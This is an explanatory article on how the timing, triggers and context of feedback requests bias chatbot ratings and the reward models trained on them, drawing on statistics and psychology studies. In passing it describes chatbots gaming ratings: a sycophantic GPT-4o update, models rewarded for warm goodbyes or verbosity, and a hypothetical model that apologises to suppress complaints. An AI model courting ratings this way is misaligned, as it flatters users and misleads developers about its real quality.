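# How the timing and context of feedback requests distort preference data

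## How feedback is requested and what it is used for

Preference data record what people like or choose, such as star ratings, thumbs-up clicks, survey answers, and picks between two options. Companies collect these data to judge products and services, and AI chatbot developers also use them to train their systems. Either the person or the company picks the moment when feedback is given, and at that moment the person may have just finished a purchase, be tired, or not yet know how things will turn out.

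A tenant whose boiler has broken down asks a chatbot what to do. It recommends that she keep paying the rent, send the landlord a dated written complaint and call the city's housing inspector. Asked to rate this advice as soon as she has read it, she can judge only its tone and plausibility, and she gives it a thumbs-up. Half an hour later she is arguing with the chatbot because she wants a letter threatening to stop the rent and it keeps recommending the complaint. When a pop-up asks her to rate the session, she chooses the lowest rating, which may reflect the advice, the argument or her discomfort in the cold flat. A week later, after the inspector has visited and the boiler is working again, she gives the same advice the highest rating in an email survey.

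### Forms of feedback request

A feedback request is any invitation to rate, even one that doesn't interrupt the user. Users of Google's Gemini chatbot see two icons under a reply, Good response and Bad response, and after clicking one they can pick a reason or write a comment, according to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*. Users decide whether and when to click. Google adds the associated conversation to the rating, so rating one reply also shares the prompts and replies around it.

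ChatGPT has had buttons of this kind since its early months. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, documented the May 2023 interface, which had thumbs icons, a text box that opened after a click and, when a user asked for a second attempt, a question about whether the new reply was better, worse or the same. Using a survey of 526 people, they argue that these features encourage quick, frequent, individual comments on the model's performance and discourage users from discussing wider issues with each other.

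When feedback is requested through a pop-up, the software determines when users are asked. Programmers using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, sometimes see the question "How is Claude doing this session?" They can set the probability that it appears, from 0 to 1, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. Anthropic stores the rating without the conversation, unless the programmer also agrees to share the transcript when asked separately.

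In a side-by-side comparison, the person chooses between two replies without scoring either. Google AI Studio, a site where developers try out Google's models, occasionally shows users two responses to one prompt and asks them to choose one. Here too, Google decides when to ask. According to Google's *Feedback*, the company records each vote along with the conversation, all the responses offered, and technical details such as which model wrote each response.

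Email surveys have the longest delay. Shoppers who opt in to Google Customer Reviews at checkout receive a one-minute survey a few days after their order arrives. Google times the email by the retailer's estimated delivery date, and says the wait lets shoppers review the whole experience. Shoppers may then open the email that evening or the following month. Some research requests are not tied to a purchase or a reply. Anthropic runs automated interviews with Claude users about their wants and needs, and uses the answers for research and to improve its models.

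### Solicited ratings and triggers

Solicited feedback is ratings that people give because someone asked, while unsolicited feedback is ratings they give on their own initiative. Microsoft distinguishes between the two in its office software. Users can open a feedback form from the Help menu at any time, and they occasionally see surveys that the company calls "system-initiated". A user who answers, dismisses or ignores one of these surveys will not see it again for some time. An always-visible thumbs button invites ratings but doesn't prompt users at any particular moment, so its ratings fall between the two types but are closer to unsolicited feedback.

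A trigger is the event or rule that makes a system ask for feedback at a given moment. It can be mostly random, as in Claude Code, or a date, as with the delivery survey. Microsoft by default sends its survey on whether people would recommend a product to 5% of an organisation's users. The trigger can also be something the customer has just said or done. Sher's *Analyze and report on Fin AI Agent CSAT* lists several options for businesses that use Fin, an AI agent for customer support. The satisfaction survey can appear when a customer replies positively, when a customer has been inactive for a set time, or when the conversation passes to a human colleague. A business that uses only the first of these surveys only customers who have just written something like "Yes, that helped".

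The survey goes out after a short pause following the positive message, 30 seconds according to Fin, so that the customer can ask a follow-up question. If the customer asks one and then sends another positive message, the survey goes out again and the customer can change the rating, so the recorded rating may not be the customer's first.

Some prompts are hard to classify. In August 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users a reminder to take a break during long sessions. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the reminder with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The second button looks like a rating, but it is also the only alternative to continuing, so a user might click it just to leave.

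### How a rating becomes training data

Not all feedback is used for training. Anthropic rules out training on answers to the Claude Code session survey. By default, it also does not train on its business customers' conversations, but when someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that if ChatGPT users who have opted out of training rate a reply, the company may still train on the whole conversation. Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that some applications use side-by-side choices to train future models, while others use them only to compare existing ones.

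*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail one way that researchers at Meta collected feedback. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and select a heart, and about one message in a thousand receives one. The researchers logged replies with the user's prompt, up to ten turns of earlier conversation, and a label of 1 if the reply got a heart or 0 if it did not. The replies labeled 0 include some that annoyed people and some sent to satisfied users who never send hearts.

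Next they trained a reward model, which is a model that learns from human judgements to score replies. Theirs started from a small Llama language model, with the part that produces text replaced by one that produces a score, and it learned from a million labelled examples. Training of this kind works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, who developed chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, give the loss for a predictor of a yes-or-no signal such as a thumbs-up:

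$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{signal}} = -\big[\,s\,\log \sigma(u_\theta(x,y)) + (1-s)\,\log\big(1-\sigma(u_\theta(x,y))\big)\big]$$

Here *x* is the context (the instructions to the chatbot and the conversation so far), and *y* is the reply. The label *s* is 1 if the user gave the signal and 0 otherwise. The reward model, with adjustable parameters θ, assigns the reply a score *u*, which can be any number. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) turns that score into a probability, and log is the natural logarithm.

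Suppose the model gives the advice to the tenant a score of 2, which means it predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.88. The loss is 0.13 if she clicks and 2.13 if she does nothing, so her silence substantially lowers the score for that kind of advice.

Hearts are so rare that Han and colleagues repeated the positive examples until they made up 10% of the training data. This repetition multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111. In the ideal case, it raises every score by the same amount, so the order of the replies stays the same, but the output is no longer the real probability that a user will send a heart.

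Paired choices need a different loss. The usual one rests on a model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

The context *x*, the parameters θ and the function σ are as before. The chosen reply is *y_c*, the rejected one is *y_r*, and *r* is the score that the reward model gives to each. In the model, the probability that a person will prefer the first of two replies is σ of its score minus the other's. This probability is 0.73 whether the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 or 11.5 and 10.5. Because it depends only on the difference, paired choices cannot show whether either reply was good. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer is often only the best of those shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

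Nie and colleagues used both losses, but their main source of reward was paired choices from trained annotators. Users supplied yes-or-no signals, which stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. The team tried five of these signals, including hearts, thumbs-down clicks and written comments, but kept only two: whether the user gave a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. It used these two only to select training examples.

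The last step changes the chatbot itself. One method is rejection sampling, in which a chatbot writes several replies to a logged prompt, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score clears a threshold. Another is reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes having the model write responses, rating them with a set of reward signals, and updating the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. OpenAI used thumbs data as one of those signals in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

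Developers normally combine several scores. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, then trained three versions of the chatbot with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. They also penalised the new versions for differing too much from the starting model.

Once the reward model has learned from users' ratings of earlier replies, it can score replies that no user has seen, without new ratings. The resulting chatbot then answers people who have never rated a reply.

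### Ratings and release decisions

Ratings also help companies decide which version of a model to release. The standard tool is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions and compares the results. Before a release, OpenAI runs one with a small number of users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns.

Han and colleagues used hearts both in training and in evaluation. They tested their three versions on at least a million prompts each. Compared with the version that ignored hearts, the version with the lower weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the version with the higher weight raised it by 28%.

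They also proposed a check before any live test. The reward model scores each candidate version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, and the company holds back a candidate whose average score falls. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, these averages correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts found in live tests. This is strong evidence that the reward model can predict hearts, but it leaves open whether more hearts mean better replies. Han and colleagues want the check to run alongside separate checks for helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

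Some release tests measure engagement instead of ratings. Nie and colleagues typically sent 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for a week, then compared how many people engaged with the characters and how much they engaged.

### The target quantity

The target quantity is what a company wants to learn from the ratings it collects, such as average satisfaction over all sessions or which of two models users prefer. It usually covers people and conversations that produced no rating. For example, Fin's satisfaction score is the percentage of ratings that are positive, but a manager reading it presumably wants to know how satisfied all customers are.

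Measured satisfaction also depends on whether the company averages over sessions or people. If one person has nine good sessions and another has a single bad one, the company can correctly report satisfaction as 90% averaged over sessions or 50% averaged over people.

A harder choice is what "satisfaction" should mean. It could mean how the tenant feels about the advice when she reads it (satisfaction in the moment), what she would choose after reflection, knowing the relevant facts (considered preference), or how much the advice helped her, whether or not she ever finds out (actual benefit).

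These can differ for ordinary reasons. On the first evening she cannot know whether the inspector will come. She might also learn that the complaint works best and still prefer the threatening letter, because standing up to the landlord matters more to her than a quick repair. Or the landlord might have fixed the boiler anyway, in which case she gives the advice full marks a week later for a repair it did not cause.

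OpenAI drew part of this distinction in August 2025, when it said it was working on better measures of ChatGPT's long-term usefulness that would go beyond "whether you liked the answer in the moment". It wants people to leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which is easier to count but measures something different.

Han and colleagues also rely on return visits. They say they do not claim to optimise satisfaction itself, and they defend hearts as a practical proxy, partly because people who send more hearts are more likely to keep using the chatbot. When the share of hearts in a person's first-day feedback measure was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The analysis controlled for some first-day activity, such as the number of prompts, but it cannot rule out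 that cheerful or enthusiastic people send more hearts and return more often whatever the chatbot tells them.

What counts as an error depends on the choice of target. The tenant's first thumbs-up may accurately record how she felt when she read the advice and still be a poor estimate of whether it helped her get the boiler repaired.

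## A model of how timing biases ratings

The tenant's ratings ranged from the lowest score to the highest within a week, although the advice stayed the same. Timing can distort ratings in six ways. Request selection and response selection determine which sessions get a rating. State effects, information effects and reactivity change the rating a person gives. Credit misassignment leaves the rating unchanged but attaches it to the wrong reply.

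### The six routes

Request selection is bias caused by asking for feedback at some moments and not at others. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies a prompt that the video game store Steam introduced in October 2019 to ask players for a review after about three hours of play. A player who gives up after forty minutes can still write a review but never sees the prompt.

Response selection arises because only some of the people who could answer do. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, give the example of copying text, which developers can treat as a sign of approval. Users copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy replies in open-ended conversation, however satisfied they are, so a developer who counts copies will underrate conversational replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations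 with Anthropic's Claude, warns of a similar problem with thumbs data, because users may be more likely to rate replies that were notably helpful or notably bad. If both extremes attract extra ratings, the average can be accurate even though the ratings exaggerate how often replies are very good or very bad.

A state effect is a change in the rating caused by the person's mood, fatigue or situation, such as the tenant's discomfort in her cold flat. An information effect is a change caused by what the person knows or does not yet know about the outcome, such as whether the inspector will come. A borrowed heater would remove the state effect without telling her anything new, and a call from the inspector would reduce the information effect even if she were still cold.

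Reactivity is a change in someone's experience, judgement or later behaviour caused by being asked for feedback or expecting to be asked. If the pop-up interrupts the tenant's argument and makes her angrier, the extra anger is reactivity, while the anger she already felt is a state effect. Someone who expects to rate every reply may start looking for mistakes, which is also reactivity.

Credit misassignment means attributing a rating to one reply when the person gave it for something else. Nie and colleagues found that users of Meta's chat characters typically gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was writing things like "have a good night". A reward model trained on those clicks can learn to score pleasant goodbyes highly, although users may have been rating the whole conversation.

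One request can involve several of these routes. The pop-up reached the tenant during an argument, while she was cold and before she knew how the advice would turn out. If the developer then assigns her low rating to the chatbot's last message, four of the six routes have affected a single data point.

### The selection identity

A short calculation gives the error that arises when only some users are asked for feedback and only some of those respond. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 chatbot sessions, the user's task succeeds in 600, and 90% of those users are satisfied. Another 300 sessions end unresolved, with 50% of users satisfied, and 100 end in conflict, with 10% satisfied. That makes 540 + 150 + 10 = 700 satisfied users, so true satisfaction is 70%.

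Let *Y* be the rating that a session would get if the user rated it, 1 for satisfied and 0 for dissatisfied. Let *p* be the response propensity, the probability that the session yields a rating. It equals the probability that the company asks times the probability that the user answers if asked, so it covers both kinds of selection. Write E for the average over all 1,000 sessions. The expected number of ratings per session is E[*p*], and the expected number of positive ratings per session is E[*pY*]. With enough ratings for chance to even out, the observed share of positive ratings is the second divided by the first. Subtracting the true share gives the selection identity:

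$$\frac{E[pY]}{E[p]} - E[Y] = \frac{E[pY]-E[p]\,E[Y]}{E[p]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y)}{E[p]}$$

The covariance, Cov(*p*, *Y*), is positive when satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating, negative when dissatisfied users are more likely to, and zero when satisfaction and the propensity to rate are uncorrelated.

Suppose the company asks after every success and only then, and everyone answers. It gets 600 ratings, 540 of them positive, and reports 90%. In the identity, E[*p*] is 0.6 and E[*pY*] is 0.54. The covariance is 0.54 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.12, and dividing by 0.6 gives a bias of 0.20, which is the gap between 90% and 70%.

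Suppose instead that the company shows a button that 1% of satisfied users and 3% of dissatisfied users press. It can expect 7 thumbs up and 9 thumbs down, or 44% positive. Here E[*p*] is 0.016 and E[*pY*] is 0.007. The covariance is 0.007 − 0.016 × 0.7 = −0.0042, and dividing by 0.016 gives −0.26, the gap between 44% and 70%. The two ways of collecting ratings give 90% and 44% positive for the same sessions.

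The bias comes from the ratio between the two groups' response rates, not from a low overall rate. If 1.6% of each group pressed the button, the covariance would be zero and the expected score would be 70%. But satisfied users press it a third as often as dissatisfied ones, so the odds of a positive rating fall to a third of their true value, from 7:3 to 7:9.

Click rates this low are realistic. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined about 36,000 turns of conversation between Google developers and an internal coding assistant. The developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. The size of the bias is harder to establish. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), Morandi and Viswanathan of Cisco cite a deployed chatbot whose estimated quality rose from 34% based on raw ratings to 83% after correction. For unequal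 clicking alone to produce that gap, dissatisfied users would have to leave ratings more than nine times as often as satisfied ones. That is possible, but the 83% is also an estimate, and it depends on the correction method.

### Why more ratings do not remove the bias

A company with millions of sessions may hope that sheer volume will make up for uneven clicking. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed why it does not. Working from a record of who actually responded instead of from propensities, he rewrote the error as a product of three factors:

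$$\text{observed mean} - \text{true mean} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

In the chatbot example, *f* is the share of sessions with a rating, σ is the standard deviation of satisfaction across all sessions, and ρ is the correlation between having a rating and being satisfied, which Meng calls the data defect correlation. For the button, *f* is 0.016, σ is 0.46 and ρ is −0.073, and the three factors again multiply to −0.26. This correlation would look negligible in most settings, but the middle factor multiplies it by almost eight because so few sessions have ratings.

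The number of ratings enters this formula only through the share *f*. If traffic grows a thousandfold and users behave as before, the share and the correlation stay the same, and so does the error. Random sampling avoids this problem because it makes the correlation zero on average, with chance variation that shrinks as the population grows.

Meng also worked out how many randomly chosen answers would be as accurate as a given set of self-selected ones. For yes-or-no ratings, this effective sample size is approximately

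$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{1}{q(1-q)}\left(\frac{f}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

where *q* is the true share of satisfied users and Δ is the difference between the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. For the button this is (1/0.21) × (0.016/0.02)², or about 3. A company with a million sessions would collect 16,000 ratings and learn about as much about overall satisfaction as from three users picked at random. Asking after every success does little better. Those ratings cover 60% of all sessions and are worth about five random answers.

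Collecting more ratings makes the wrong answer look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With 16 ratings, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 68%, wide enough to show the company that it knows little. With 16,000, it runs from 43.0% to 44.5%, but the true figure is still 70%.

His main evidence came from the 2016 US presidential election, where the result later revealed the true average. In a large survey, he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding and planning to vote for Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 random answers. In *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, Chooi (2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 and found a similar-sized bias in the same direction. Before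 weighting, state samples of 85 to 4,222 people each predicted Trump's vote share only as accurately as 12 to 22 random answers would.

Collecting more ratings helps if it narrows the gap between the two groups' click rates. If a more prominent button raises both rates tenfold, to 10% and 30%, the score stays at 44%. If a reminder brings them to 10% and 12%, the score rises to 66%. The company cannot tell from the ratings which of these happened. As Meng points out, a sample contains only people who responded, so it gives no direct information about how they differ from those who did not.

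### Missing at random and missing not at random

How much of the bias a company can correct depends on why the other ratings are missing. Ratings are "missing at random" if recorded facts fully explain any systematic difference between the sessions with ratings and those without. The name is misleading, because some sessions can still be much more likely than others to yield a rating.

Suppose the company's logs show how each session ended. Users leave a rating in 10% of successful sessions, 2% of unresolved ones and 10% of those that end in conflict, and within each group satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to do so. The company gets 76 ratings, of which 58 are positive, so the simple average is 76%. On average, the ratings in each group match its true satisfaction rate (90%, 50% and 10%), so the company can weight them by how common each ending is and recover the overall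 rate of 70%. If the logs did not show how sessions ended, the missing ratings would be "missing not at random", because the company would have no recorded data to explain why satisfied users were over-represented.

*User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, 2019) includes a second condition for weighting, which is that every user must have some chance of giving a rating. Asking only after success breaks this condition. The company has no ratings from the other 400 sessions, so it can conclude only that overall satisfaction is between 54% and 94%.

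The button is the harder case, because satisfaction itself affects who clicks. Even within sessions that ended the same way, dissatisfied users are three times as likely to leave a rating. In 100,000 sessions the company can expect these clicks:

| How the session ended | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share positive | True satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 540 | 180 | 75% | 90% |
| Unresolved | 150 | 450 | 25% | 50% |
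| Conflict | 10 | 270 | 4% | 10% |

Weighting the three groups correctly raises the estimate from 44% to 53%, which is still 17 points too low. The company can't detect the problem from the clicks alone, because a much worse chatbot that satisfied only 44% of its users, all of whom were equally likely to click, would produce the same totals. To distinguish the two chatbots, the company needs other data, such as answers from a random sample of users who would not normally click.

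### When bias cancels in a comparison

Often a company only wants to know which of two models is better, and a bias that affects both equally would not change the answer. We can call the chatbot described so far model A. Model B succeeds in 80% of sessions, and 85% of its users are satisfied after a success and 30% after a failure. Its overall satisfaction is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30% = 74%, four percentage points higher than model A's.

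The button preserves this ranking if users of both models click at the same rates. Model B then scores 49% and model A 44%. Both scores are about 25 points too low, and the gap is five points instead of four. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that a review prompt preserves the order of products if it multiplies the odds of a positive review by the same factor for every product, but can change the order if the factor differs between products.

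Asking only after success reverses the ranking, with 90% for model A and 85% for model B. Model A also leads among the remaining sessions, by 40% to 30%, so it wins in both groups and loses overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The following breakdown of the same 1,000 tasks shows how it can happen:

| Tasks | Satisfied with model A | Satisfied with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 600 that succeed with either model | 540 (90%) | 540 (90%) |
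| 200 that succeed only with model B | 100 (50%) | 140 (70%) |
| 200 that succeed with neither | 60 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| All 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 740 (74%) |

Model B does at least as well on every type of task. It also turns 200 unresolved sessions into successes, perhaps after a long struggle, and those users are less pleased than people whose tasks were easy. Their ratings lower model B's average among successful sessions. The sessions that remain unresolved are the most difficult ones, which lowers model B's average in that group too.

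The overall figure is sometimes the wrong one to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) gives the example of early Covid-19 data, in which Italy had a higher fatality rate than China overall but a lower one in every age group. Patients' ages were fixed before they fell ill, so comparing people of the same age removes a difference that had nothing to do with their treatment. But a chatbot session succeeds or fails after the model has done its work, so comparing only successful sessions removes part of what makes model B better.

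Randomly assigning users to the two models does not solve this. It balances the groups at the start, but selecting on something the model has influenced can unbalance them again. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show that the resulting bias can be of any size and in either direction, and that a larger sample does not remove it. They found that 35 of 75 experimental studies published in leading political science journals between 2012 and 2014 made this mistake by selecting or adjusting for something the treatment could have changed.

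A model can also change who answers. Suppose model C satisfies 70% of users, like model A, but apologises so readily that only 1.5% of dissatisfied users click, instead of 3%. It gets 7 thumbs up for every 4.5 thumbs down, a score of 61% against model A's 44%, even though it satisfies no more users. Yildiz and colleagues at Google simulated a milder version. Users in both arms of a randomised test were equally satisfied, but 15% answered the survey in one arm and 9% in the other, and whether they answered also depended on how satisfied they were. The survey showed a false difference in satisfaction of seven percentage points.

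Bias cancels when the company compares the models in the same contexts and the same kinds of people answer at the same rates for each model. Suppose it assigns users to the models at random and surveys everyone who was online at eight in the evening. Tired users may rate both models five points lower, but the difference between the models stays the same. That difference describes evening users, and it holds for everyone only if the models differ by as much at other times of day.

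Side-by-side choices nearly meet these conditions, since one person judges both replies to the same prompt in the same mood. But the company still decides which prompts to use. If it shows two replies in the middle of an argument, users can pick the one that handles the argument better, but their choice doesn't reward a model that would have avoided it.

### When the rating itself changes

The selection identity assumes that each person who answers gives the rating the company is trying to measure. Meng's formula makes the same assumption, and he describes errors in the answers as a much harder problem. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to a critique of large Covid-19 surveys, argues that his formula therefore does not apply directly to surveys with measurement error.

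The identity needs a second term to cover such errors. Let *d* be the rating a person actually gives minus the rating that matches the target quantity. Then

$$\text{observed mean} - \text{true mean} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(p,Y)}{E[p]} + \frac{E[p\,d]}{E[p]}$$

The new term is the average shift among the people who answer. Suppose all 1,000 users answer, but 50 satisfied users give a thumbs-down because they are tired. The first term is zero because everyone answered, but the company reports 65% instead of 70%. If it asks only after success, and relief leads 30 of the 60 dissatisfied users it asks to give a thumbs-up, it reports 95%. Selection accounts for 20 points of the 25-point error, and the state effect accounts for the other five.

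Information effects enter the formula in the same way. Because *d* depends on the target quantity, so does their size.

Reactivity can also affect users who don't answer. If a pop-up annoys users and they close it without rating anything, their satisfaction falls, but the company can't detect the drop by comparing the ratings it receives. It would have to withhold the pop-up from some randomly chosen users and compare the two groups on something it can observe for everyone, such as whether they come back.

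Credit misassignment can leave the overall average rating unchanged. If every user rates the session accurately by clicking on the chatbot's final message, the company gets an exact count of satisfied users. But a reward model trained on the same clicks wrongly treats them as ratings of the final message alone. Nie and colleagues found a related problem in the middle of conversations. Users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. The model trained on those clicks came to favor long-winded answers over clarifying questions, even though a question may have made the good answer possible.

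## Survey and laboratory experiments on mood, memory and question context

The tenant was cold and in the middle of an argument when she gave her session the lowest rating. To measure how much a person's state affects a rating, an experimenter has to change that state without changing what the person is judging. Psychologists have done this since about 1970, when they showed people happy or sad films, or put them in a hot, crowded room, to see whether this changed how much they liked someone else. In the most influential experiments, a decade later, people judged their own lives.

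### Mood, weather and life satisfaction

Schwarz and Clore (1983), in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*, reported two experiments. In the first, 61 undergraduates sat in a small, dark, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event from their lives in detail, and then rated their satisfaction with life as a whole. The experimenters told some students that the room had made others feel tense and depressed, told some that it had made others feel elated, and told the rest nothing.

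The story about the room helped to separate two explanations. Sadness might lower people's ratings of their lives by bringing other sad memories to mind. Blaming the room should then make little difference, because the memories are still there. Or people might ask themselves how they feel about their lives and mistake a passing mood for the answer. They should then disregard the mood once they can blame it on something else. The results favoured the second explanation. Students who had described a sad event rated their lives lower than those who had described a happy one, but not if they could blame the room for their mood.

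For the second experiment, an interviewer phoned students, pretending to call from out of town. Schwarz and Clore (2003) later recounted in *Mood as Information* that some calls were made on the first two sunny days of spring and others several days into a new spell of rain. Among the 84 participants, those called on sunny days reported more satisfying lives. The difference disappeared if the interviewer first asked, "By the way, how's the weather down there?" Again the question affected only people in the worse mood, who rated their lives higher once they had thought about the rain.

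Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts the effect at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. That is larger than the difference of about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse.

Later researchers doubted that mood could matter so much. *Reevaluating the Strengths and Weaknesses of Self-Report Measures of Subjective Well-Being* (Lucas, 2018) describes a review by Yap and colleagues (2017), which found that experiments on mood and life satisfaction averaged only 11 participants per condition. Such small groups can reliably detect only very large effects, and the experiments typically reported effects of between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations. (A standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary, is about 1.6 points out of ten for life satisfaction.) A sad writing task can lower life satisfaction only by first lowering mood, so it should affect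 life satisfaction less than it affects mood. Yet the published effects on life satisfaction were at least as large as the usual effects of such tasks on mood.

Yap and colleagues then ran nine replications with five to ten times as many participants as the originals. Most found no significant effect, and the average effect was about 0.15 standard deviations, or roughly a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

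The weather results are less consistent. Lucas and Lawless examined answers from almost a million US residents and found no sign that the day's weather affected life satisfaction, even when it was unusual for the season. Simonsohn describes the effect in an Australian survey with 90,000 observations as basically zero. Feddersen and colleagues, who analysed that survey, report that day-to-day weather affects life satisfaction about as much as acquiring a mild disability. These descriptions may be compatible if a mild disability also lowers life satisfaction only slightly. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, reports on a large Chinese study that found slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days.

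Defenders of the 1983 result can say that the first sunny days of spring are special and that large surveys average over ordinary ones. Simonsohn answers that the effect came from the rainy days, which fell several days into a rainy spell and so resembled the days before them. Schwarz objected that his experiment concerned how people explain their moods, and that the large surveys never measured mood. This is a fair point. Denissen (2008) matched the online diaries of 1,233 people with weather records and found that weather had only a small average effect on mood, so answers given on rainy days are weak evidence of how mood affects ratings. The replications by Yap and colleagues are better evidence because they tested the effect of mood itself.

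A small effect of mood on life satisfaction remains. Lucas also describes a study in which Eid and Diener measured both repeatedly over three months and found that people's moods varied considerably while their life satisfaction stayed much the same. Simonsohn does not conclude that the theory is wrong, and Lucas thinks people probably sometimes use mood as a shortcut, alongside better information about their lives.

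Mood can also move a rating in the opposite direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment that placed participants in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room were more satisfied with their lives but less satisfied with their housing, perhaps because their dormitories seemed worse by comparison. The experiment comes from the same period as the small mood studies, so its result is uncertain. But the housing rating is closer than the life rating to what companies collect, and a company can't assume that cheerful customers will always rate it higher.

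Schwarz and Clore also distinguish moods from emotions. An angry person usually knows what they are angry about, so their anger is less likely to affect their judgements of unrelated things. Schwarz and Clore suggest that anger may affect these judgements most after it fades into a general irritation with no obvious source. If so, the tenant might judge the chatbot fairly while she is furious with her landlord but mark it down an hour later.

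### The peak-end rule

Someone who rates a session when it ends is judging it from memory, even if it lasted only half an hour. According to the peak-end rule, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and give little weight to how long it lasted.

*Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (2025) describes an early test that used cold water. Participants held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which most people still found painful, but less so. When asked which trial they would repeat, most chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter trial and more. *When More Pain is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman and colleagues, 1993) also describes an experiment with film clips, each of which had two versions,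 one three times as long as the other. Viewers rated their feelings continuously and then gave an overall rating. A weighted average of the most extreme and the last of the continuous ratings predicted the overall rating well, and taking the clip's length into account did not improve the prediction.

Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) studied how hospital patients remembered pain. According to Shadmehr (2013), 154 patients had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and 133 had lithotripsy, which breaks up hardened masses such as kidney stones. Patients rated their pain every minute and afterwards judged the total pain. Their judgements closely tracked the pain at the worst moment and during the last three minutes, and they did not remember long procedures as particularly bad.

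Patients whose procedures ended painfully may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their memories. Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, addressed this by randomly varying the ending for 682 patients. In about half of the procedures, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it, which was uncomfortable but hurt less than what came before. Patients did not know which group they were in. They reported their pain every minute by moving a marker on a screen, and rated the total discomfort after the sedatives had worn off.

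| Average result | Standard ending | Milder ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain, 0–10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, 0–10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Average pain throughout, 0–10 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Remembered discomfort, 0–10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Returned for another colonoscopy | 48% | 53% |

The milder ending lowered remembered discomfort by half a point, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Some of this drop may have been accurate, because extra minutes of mild discomfort reduce the average pain of a procedure. Average pain did fall slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, but remembered discomfort fell further. The patients' memories were misleading as a measure of total pain, because the extra minutes could only add to it.

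Chance could also explain the gap in return rates. But the standard group happened to include more people who had already had a colonoscopy and more with abnormal findings, and both kinds of patient are more likely to return. After adjusting for these differences and for the reason for the examination, Redelmeier and colleagues estimated that the milder ending raised the odds of returning by 41% (confidence interval 2% to 96%).

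The trial supports a weaker version of the rule than the one people usually quote. Remembered discomfort correlated at 0.56 with average pain, 0.44 with the worst pain, 0.33 with pain in the last three minutes and 0.32 with pain in the first three. Duration hardly mattered, with a correlation of 0.10. Endings change what people remember, but these patients' memories also reflected the rest of the procedure.

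When a company asks for ratings at the end of a session, two equally good sessions can therefore get different ratings because one ended more pleasantly. A chatbot could get slightly higher ratings by saying a warm goodbye, without giving better advice. The timing of a request can also determine which part of a session counts as the ending. When the pop-up reached the tenant, the argument was both the worst and the most recent part of her session. If it had appeared after she and the chatbot had agreed on a letter, the argument would still have been the worst part, but no longer the most recent.

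A rating distorted in this way can still help a company predict what customers will do, because people decide whether to come back based on what they remember. Among patients who ranked the colonoscopy as the worst of eight unpleasant experiences, 45% returned, compared with 64% of those who ranked it as the least bad.

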